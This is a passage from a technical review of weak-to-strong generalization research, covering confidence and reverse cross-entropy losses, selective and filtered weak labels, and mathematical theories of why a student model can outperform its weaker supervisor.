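EleutherAI also tested the main loss, with α at 0.5. Its eight-billion-parameter student did better with the loss than without it on 16 of 21 datasets. But two statistical tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is only weak evidence that the loss helps on a typical dataset.

Those p-values are surprisingly high for 16 wins out of 21. If the loss made no difference and each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time (this report's calculation). The likely explanation is that the loss did more harm on the datasets where it hurt than good on a typical dataset where it helped.

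The small effect is consistent with the 2023 results. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's plot and found that the loss had made little difference in that range either.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, tested the loss on a reward-modeling task, judging which of two responses is more harmless. Their students were GPT-2 models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. The loss improved accuracy slightly. They set α to only 0.2 because they trained in batches of 16 and worried that the loss would be unstable. At that setting, a label can still reverse the student's answer if the supervisor is more than 62.5% confident (calculated here), so they applied the loss much more mildly than OpenAI did.

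Their main proposal was to swap the roles of student and supervisor in the cross-entropy formula. If p is the student's probability and q is the supervisor's, this reverse cross-entropy is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

The swap makes the supervisor's confidence matter much more. When the student's probability is 0.2, raising the supervisor's from 0.55 to 0.99 makes the label's pull on the student about 2.3 times stronger under ordinary cross-entropy and about 23 times stronger under the reverse version (calculated here). Labels therefore have little effect on the student when the supervisor's probability is close to 0.5.

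Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 comparisons with GPT-2 models. When Yao and colleagues added the confidence term to each version, the reverse version was consistently better. With Pythia models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12 settings. Reverse cross-entropy is also risky because it gives the most weight to a supervisor's confident mistakes.

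*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a compromise that switches between ordinary and reverse cross-entropy depending on whether the supervisor's confidence is below a cutoff.

The largest student in these later tests was Qwen-14B. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* paired it with two supervisors on three of OpenAI's language tasks: SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading). The table shows PGR for naive finetuning, the confidence loss, the product loss and the study's own selective method.

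| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Naive | Confidence loss | Product loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 46% | 61% | 59% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 4% | −11% | −16% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 21% | 27% | 28% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 45% | 59% | 58% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 18% | 33% | 32% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 21% | 21% | 36% | 45% |

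The confidence loss clearly helped in four of the six cases, made no real difference in one and hurt performance in the other. The product loss did about as well or better in most cases, although it did poorly in 2023.

In OpenAI's results, the loss helped most when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. Here, it added an average of 10 points of PGR with the stronger supervisor but only 2 with GPT-2 (averages calculated for this report). Most of the difference comes from BoolQ, where the loss raised PGR when the labels were 79% accurate and lowered it when they were 65% accurate.

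Qwen-14B scored 89.9% on BoolQ when trained on correct labels, so it could learn the task. But for the confidence loss to work, the student must also be giving good answers by the time the loss begins to reinforce them. GPT-2's poor labels may have left Qwen-14B giving many wrong answers at that point. Bad labels early in training would matter less for a model as capable as GPT-4, which could do many such tasks from a prompt.

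### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

The confidence loss applies the same α to every example in a batch, including those where the supervisor is much more likely to be right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tries to decide question by question:

1. The researchers give the student questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers, and record which ones it gets right.
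2. They train the student to predict from a question alone whether it will answer correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know".
3. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8.
4. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, after a small adjustment toward the labels of similar questions in the same batch.

The scores look sensible on individual questions. The student's P(IK) was 99.6% for whether unregulated cell division causes cancer, but 13.4% for whether nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain to form "acid snow", a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one.

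The selective method had the highest PGR in every row of the table, but choosing between labels does not explain all of its advantage. As a control, the researchers trained a student to predict P(IK) but used the weak labels for every question. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, average PGR was 28% for naive finetuning, 42% for this control and 52% for the full method (averages calculated here). More than half of the improvement therefore appeared without selection, perhaps because the student had trained on ARC's correct answers. The differences in accuracy are also small. On SciQ, the full method scored 90.6% and naive finetuning 88.1%.

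A larger problem is that P(IK) may be unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. After training on ARC, P(IK) separated the questions the student could answer from those the student couldn't with an ROC AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K's math problems, its AUC was 0.48, no better than chance. People supervising a superhuman model could train P(IK) only on questions whose answers they can check, and would then have to rely on it for much harder ones.

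Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use trust functions, which estimate whether the supervisor is right. For multiple-choice questions, they trained the function on correct answers from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and used it to filter labels on five other datasets. OLMo2-13B averaged 80.9% with the filtered labels, almost as high as with ground truth. Filtering by the supervisor's confidence reached only 75.1%, barely better than naive finetuning. Qwen3-14B had less to gain and reached 87.1%, about the same as with ground truth.

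They also offer a way to decide how strict the filter should be. Someone checks a small sample of labels from the target task and counts the share r of wrong ones among the n that pass a given cutoff. With probability 1 − δ, the true share of wrong labels at that cutoff is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The researchers choose the loosest cutoff that keeps this bound below a limit such as 10%. In their test, that cutoff kept 16% of the labels. The method can make weak supervision safer, but only on tasks where someone can check the sample correctly.

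Some of the methods that AI agents found in the automated study by Wen and colleagues avoid this need for correct labels. One keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representations, for instance because similar examples have the same label. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences. Another measures how much the student's loss on each example falls during a trial run. If the loss barely falls, the method treats the label as probably wrong and moves it toward 0.5. This method reached 0.62.

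A third method, the one that brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, uses Bayes' rule to weigh each label against the student's own prediction. This comes close to a confidence loss with a separate α for each example. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, a "yes" label that is right 70% of the time raises this to 0.37, and one that is right 95% of the time raises it to 0.83 (calculated here). A sufficiently reliable label can therefore change the student's answer, which cannot happen for a single example under the confidence loss once α reaches 0.5.

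These methods still depend on the student's judgment. If the student's representations group answers by how convincing they sound, labels that reward convincing answers will seem to fit well.

### Tasks that generate text

The confidence loss is hard to apply to a model that writes free-form answers. Making half the answers "yes" has no equivalent when the model chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities. Burns and colleagues say their balancing rule is practical only for tasks with few possible answers, and suggest that the product loss might be easier to adapt.

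*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) addresses one of the obstacles, that two models may split the same text into different tokens. It converts the weak model's confidence into a score for each word, then divides that score among the student's tokens, with lower targets for tokens the student finds less likely. This gives every token a soft label, which researchers can use much as they would in classification.

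Selecting labels is easier to extend to generated text, at least when the text ends in an answer that someone can check. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had small models write solutions to competition mathematics problems. They used a trust function, trained on easier problems, to choose solutions for the student's reinforcement learning. About 69% of the chosen solutions had the right answer. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, which itself scored 4.3%.

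| Student | Untrained | Naive | Filtered | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

Filtering added 2.4 points for the smaller student and 0.6 for the larger one. Naive training had already brought both students fairly close to their ceilings, so there was little left to gain.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) comes closer to testing the confidence loss itself on generated text. The study used a weak teacher to teach GPT-4o-mini a style of answering. The researchers could not change OpenAI's training objective, so they gave the student two answers to every question, one from the weak teacher and one that the strong model had written. This resembles a blend with α at 0.5, except that the strong model's answers stay fixed during training.

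The student's answers became more accurate than with training on the weak teacher's answers alone, but the student picked up less of the new style. The strong model already had the knowledge to answer accurately, and training on its own answers helped to preserve that knowledge. Only the weak teacher's answers contained the new style, so mixing in the strong model's answers diluted it. A confidence loss could similarly weaken learning when people train a model to follow preferences it doesn't already share, because it would reduce the influence of labels that conflict with the model's old habits.

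## Mathematical explanations of students that beat their labels

A student trained on weak labels can improve on them only if something keeps it from copying their mistakes. Mathematical work since 2024 has proposed that the student may be unable to represent the mistakes, may be unable to fit them without getting similar examples wrong, or may run out of training time or data before it learns them. Most of the proofs are about models far simpler than a language model, and the results differ on whether a larger student helps.

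### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that output a number, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth. They proved that, under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and its supervisor's. A student that still disagrees with its supervisor after training is therefore better than the supervisor by at least the misfit.

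The proof requires the set of functions the student can learn to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds if finetuning changes only a linear output layer. The set must also contain the true function, and training must find the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's.

For example, suppose each model predicts a number as a weighted sum of two uncorrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared error between two models is then the squared distance between their pairs of weights. The true weights are (1, 0) and the supervisor's are (0.8, 0.5), so the supervisor's error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. A student that can use only the first feature fits the supervisor's labels best with weights (0.8, 0). Its misfit is 0.5² = 0.25 and its error is 0.2² = 0.04, exactly 0.29 − 0.25.

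The general proof uses the same geometry. Let t be the truth, w the supervisor and s the trained student. For two functions a and b, |a − b|² denotes the average squared difference between them and ⟨a, b⟩ denotes the average of their product.

1. Both s and t are in the student's set, so every point s + λ(t − s) on the line between them is too, for λ from 0 to 1.
2. None of these points is closer to w than s is, because s is the closest point in the set. Expanding the squared distance gives 2λ⟨s − w, t − s⟩ + λ²|t − s|² ≥ 0.
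3. Dividing by λ and letting λ shrink to zero gives ⟨s − w, t − s⟩ ≥ 0. In the triangle formed by the three points, the angle at s is at least 90 degrees.
4. Since |w − t|² = |w − s|² + |s − t|² + 2⟨s − w, t − s⟩, it follows that |w − t|² ≥ |w − s|² + |s − t|². The supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

A student can have a large misfit and still be worse than its supervisor. If the student in the example could use only the second feature, it would end up at (0, 0.5). Its misfit would be 0.64, but its error would be 1.25, over four times its supervisor's. The inequality fails because the student's set no longer contains the truth. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only get close to the truth and are trained on a limited number of labels. Its extra error terms vanish as the student's best possible fit improves and the number of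 labels grows.

They tested the idea by predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student was a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were two-layer networks with much less pretraining. The students' gains closely followed their misfits. On one dataset, though, all eight students had errors 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the exact inequality allows, on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2 (differences calculated here), so the extra terms matter in practice.

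### Why capacity alone does not help

If the student in the example can use both features, it copies the supervisor exactly at (0.8, 0.5), so the misfit is zero and the error stays at 0.29. Adding functions to a student's set can only bring it closer to the supervisor, which lowers the gain that the inequality guarantees.

A larger student therefore needs something besides extra capacity to gain more. Charikar and colleagues argue that a model's strength comes from the quality of its representations, the features it computes from the input. A good representation makes it easy for a simple output layer to express the truth and hard for it to express the supervisor's mistakes.

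One of their simulations separates the two properties. With plenty of pretraining data, an eight-layer student outperformed its two-layer supervisor. When the researchers cut the data from ten pretraining tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the student learned worse features than its supervisor and ended up less accurate.

### Why a larger student may be needed

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* gives a different reason for size to matter. It considers all the supervisors that training could have produced, for example from different samples of data, and studies the average result. Its inequality has the form

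student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε.

The last term, ε, is zero if the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. The proof does not require a convex set or one that contains the truth. It covers Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the measure underlying cross-entropy.

For squared error, the study works through an example in which the student has many random features and trains with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). Each supervisor's weights are a fixed vector plus random noise with variance B. The student sees n labeled inputs with d dimensions each, where n is smaller than d. As the student grows, ε falls to zero while the misfit falls only to

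B(1 − n/d).

With B = 1 and a quarter as many labels as dimensions, a very large student's average error is 0.75 lower than its supervisor's.

A large student is guaranteed a gain in this example, but not the largest possible gain, because the misfit shrinks as the student grows. The example is also unusually favorable, because the fixed part of the supervisors' weights has a bounded length while the noise grows with the number of dimensions. Almost everything in the labels is therefore noise, and a student can improve just by reproducing less of it.

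The study's experiments with language models gave mixed results on student size. With GPT-2 as the supervisor and ordinary cross-entropy loss, GPT2-Large outperformed GPT2-Medium on both preference datasets. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, Qwen-14B did slightly worse than Qwen-7B on harmlessness (96.0% against 96.5%) and clearly worse on a second dataset of human preferences (66.0% against 68.5%).

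### Correcting labels through similar examples

Having to treat similar examples alike can also stop a student from copying a mistake. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with film reviews. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and not at all if the counts are equal.

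The rule would label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive. If the reviewer had written "horrible" instead of "incredible", the rule would have labeled the review correctly. A student that gives both versions the same answer has to contradict one of the labels. If most similar reviews are labeled correctly, the student fits the labels best by contradicting the wrong one.

Lang and colleagues use a number c to measure how well wrongly labeled examples connect to correctly labeled ones. For any large enough group of correctly labeled examples that the student answers correctly and consistently, the fraction of wrongly labeled examples that have a neighbor in the group must be at least c times the fraction of correctly labeled examples that are in the group.

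Suppose that 11 of 100 negative reviews have wrong labels and c is 0.85. If the student is right and consistent on 86 of the other 89, then at least 0.85 × 86/89 = 82% of the 11, or about nine, have a neighbor among those 86. The student must also answer those nine correctly, so it makes about five mistakes, compared with the supervisor's 11.

If the student always gives neighbors the same answer, the theorem reduces to

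student's error ≤ m + α − 1.5cα,

where α is the share of wrong labels and m is the share of labels the student disagrees with. The student is certain to beat its labels if m is below 1.5cα. A further term raises the bound when the student is inconsistent between neighbors, and the theorem also requires m to be fairly small and α to be below one half.

To test this, Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model, and used automatically generated paraphrases as neighbors. The table shows the worst results from five training runs, with bounds from a slightly tighter version of the theorem.

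| Reviews | Wrong labels | c | Student's disagreement with labels | Bound on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the bad labels on negative reviews. On positive reviews, where the connection was weaker, the theorem could not guarantee an improvement, and the student did slightly worse than its labels.

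The correction fails if too few of the wrongly labeled examples have correctly labeled neighbors. For instance, when OpenAI's researchers put all the errors on the longest prompts, most paraphrases of a mislabeled prompt would have been long and mislabeled too. The correction also fails if the student doesn't treat neighbors alike. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule perfectly.

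The same reasoning applies to unlabeled examples. Among reviews the rule did not label, the student was wrong on at most 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones. This helps explain why a student can do well on the kinds of examples a filter removes from its training data.

The theorem does not include the student's size, but a larger student should do better if pretraining has made it more consistent across paraphrases, and worse if it uses its extra capacity to memorize exceptions.

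### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that a student doesn't need pretraining to beat its supervisor. Their models are two-layer networks. Each unit in the first layer computes a random feature, and training adjusts only how the second layer combines these features. The student has many more features than the supervisor. The supervisor trains on unlimited correct data, so all its mistakes come from having too few features.

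The student starts with all its weights at zero and learns some patterns faster than others. In a very wide student, the share of a pattern that it has learned after training for time t is

1 − e^(−ψt),

where ψ is the speed for that pattern. If the truth consists of patterns that the student learns quickly, and the supervisor's mistakes are spread over many that it learns slowly, the student picks up the truth first.

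The earlier example shows the effect if the student can use both features but learns the second ten times more slowly than the first. Because it can use both, full training would make it copy the supervisor.

| Training time | Student's weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.51, 0.05) | 0.25 |
| 3.5 | (0.78, 0.15) | 0.07 |
| 10 | (0.80, 0.32) | 0.14 |
| 50 | (0.80, 0.50) | 0.29 |

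At the best stopping time, the student's error is a quarter of its supervisor's. With more training, the student also learns the supervisor's mistake and loses its advantage.

A student trained from zero can improve on its supervisor only by a limited amount. Suppose the truth has an average squared size of 1 and the supervisor's error is L. Since the supervisor is the best fit its features allow, its predictions have an average squared size of 1 − L. Training from zero can only reproduce shrunken versions of the patterns in those predictions, so the student's predictions are no larger than the supervisor's. By the triangle inequality, the student's error is at least (1 − √(1 − L))², which is at least L²/4. A chain of such students shrinks the patterns further, so bootstrapping can't get around the limit. A pretrained student might, because it can start with parts of the truth that the labels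 lack.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) showed that a student can come close to this limit. If training stops at a good time, the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of its supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to about a hundredth. This result relies on an approximation that closely matched the paper's simulations, and it assumes that all patterns in the target are learned at the same speed. If the speeds differ, the patterns may need different stopping times, and the improvement can be smaller.

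The limit applies to squared error. A classifier's prediction only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, so shrunken predictions can still be correct. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* studies a simplified classification problem in which the weak labels are close to random guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalizes or makes predictions that are also close to random guesses.

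Students can also improve faster than their supervisors as data grows. A model's error often falls as a power of the number of training examples, n. If a supervisor's error falls as n^(−0.5) and a student's as n^(−1), 100 times as much data cuts the supervisor's error by a factor of 10 and the student's by a factor of 100. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student can have a better exponent than its supervisor. In some cases, the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the supervisor's error never falls to zero.

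If the supervisor is already optimally tuned, the student cannot improve the exponent. If most of the supervisor's error comes from noise in its own training data, a student with the right size and regularization (a penalty on large weights) can always improve it. If most of the error comes from the supervisor being too simple or too heavily regularized, Wu and colleagues found an improvement only in some settings. A small language model is probably closer to this last case.

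### Students limited by data or width

Zeinalpour and Najafi proved that in linear regression, a student can beat its supervisor even if both have the same capacity and train to completion. In their setup, the supervisor learns from noisy ground-truth labels, and the student then perfectly fits the supervisor's predictions on new inputs, using the smallest weights that will do so.

If the inputs have p dimensions and the student trains on at least p labels, only the supervisor's weights fit the labels. With m labels, where m is less than p, the student keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its training inputs. On average, it keeps more of the directions in which the inputs vary most. This helps if those directions contain more of the true signal and less of the supervisor's noise. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the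 student loses signal and noise at the same rate and does not improve on the supervisor.

In one simulation with 400 dimensions, the student did worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more, though its advantage vanished as the number of labels approached 400. In a noisier simulation, students did better than their supervisors with one or two labels, worse with about 3 to 29, and better again with more.

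Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied random-feature students with more features than their supervisor. The scarcer of labels and features controls how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. For 400 input dimensions, of which 20 matter for the task, and a supervisor with 16 features, their formulas give the following predictions (calculated here).

| Weak labels | Student widths that beat the supervisor |
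|---|---|
| 200 | about 26 to 94 features, and above 430 |
| 800 | about 25 to 395 features |

Even in this simple model, the effect of student size depends on the number of labels. With 200 labels, making the student larger first helps, then hurts, then helps again. The worst results come when the student has about as many features as labels, because its fit is then very unstable. With 800 labels, any student with more than 400 features copies its supervisor exactly.

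### Comparing the theories with the experiments

Explanations based on representations fit the language results best. If larger pretrained models have features that express the truth more directly, they can recover more of the gap while agreeing less with their supervisor, as OpenAI's students did. The SciQ probe results are also consistent with this explanation, since a student that had all its supervisor's features gained little. The study of partly pretrained models supports it too, because students with the same number of parameters improved as pretraining progressed.

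This account doesn't predict the trend, because it depends on the assumption that larger models have better representations. The Bregman example, by contrast, predicts that the gain shrinks toward a minimum as students grow, which doesn't match the rising recovery on language tasks.

A small extension of the first example can produce either a high or a low PGR. Let the truth be (1, 1, 0) and the supervisor (0.8, 0, 0.5), so the supervisor has no information about the second feature. Its squared error is 1.29. The table compares three students, with PGR calculated from squared error.

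| Student | Weights after weak supervision | Error | Ceiling model's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, uses only the first feature | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1.04 | 1.00 | 86% |
| Large, uses the first two separately | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1.04 | 0 | 19% |
| Large, has learned to use the first two together | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 0.72 | 0 | 44% |

The second student's case resembles the chess results. Correct labels would teach it to use the second feature, but weak labels contain no information about that feature. The ceiling improves while the student's error stays the same, so PGR falls. Uzunoğlu and colleagues list gaps in the labels like this one, along with inherited mistakes, among the reasons theorists give for why weakly supervised students fall short of their ceilings.

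The third student is more like a language model that already has the concept. Pretraining has joined the two features, so labels that reflect only one also lead the student to the other. The student has the same ceiling as the second but recovers over twice as much of the gap. Chess and language could therefore differ in whether pretraining has joined the parts of the skill, although no one has checked this in the models' representations.

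The example doesn't explain two of the chess results. Larger chess students agreed with their supervisor less, but the first two students in the example have the same misfit, 0.25. Some chess students also did worse than before training, which can't happen in the example because its students start with no ability to lose.

The theory of early stopping best explains why some students overfit to weak labels in a single pass through the data. Its random-feature student effectively trains on unlimited new examples, so it can't be memorizing them. It gets worse because it eventually learns the supervisor's consistent mistakes. The theory doesn't explain why much larger students tended to peak earlier, because it treats the student as infinitely wide.

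The equal-capacity theory gives another possible reason for the same decline. During a single pass, training time and the number of different labels seen increase together, so the 2023 curves can't show which one matters. Researchers could separate them by comparing one pass through a large dataset with several passes through a small one, with the number of training steps held equal.

### What the theories leave out

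The largest omission in these theories is real pretraining. Most use random features or assume good ones, and in many, finetuning changes only the output layer. OpenAI finetuned whole models, so the weak labels could also change the features. The theorem in the study of partly pretrained models includes a pretrained starting point, but for a very simple model. None of the theories can predict a model's PGR on a new task from its size and pretraining data.

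Most of these explanations also don't account for mistakes that the supervisor and student share. In the random-feature models, the two get their features independently, so the supervisor's mistakes have no particular connection to what the student learns easily. But two language models trained on similar text may have the same misconceptions. In the early-stopping example, the student's best error was 0.07 because it learned the supervisor's mistake ten times more slowly than the truth. If it learned both at the same speed, its best error would be 0.28, almost as bad as the supervisor's 0.29. Similar examples also don't help the student correct a mistake if it groups them by the same misconception.

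A student might even have a feature that predicts its supervisor's labels. It could then match the labels using that feature alone, with zero misfit and no improvement over the supervisor, much as in OpenAI's test with the supervisor's answer in the prompt. The theories allow for such a feature, but they don't predict when pretraining will produce it or whether the student will use it.
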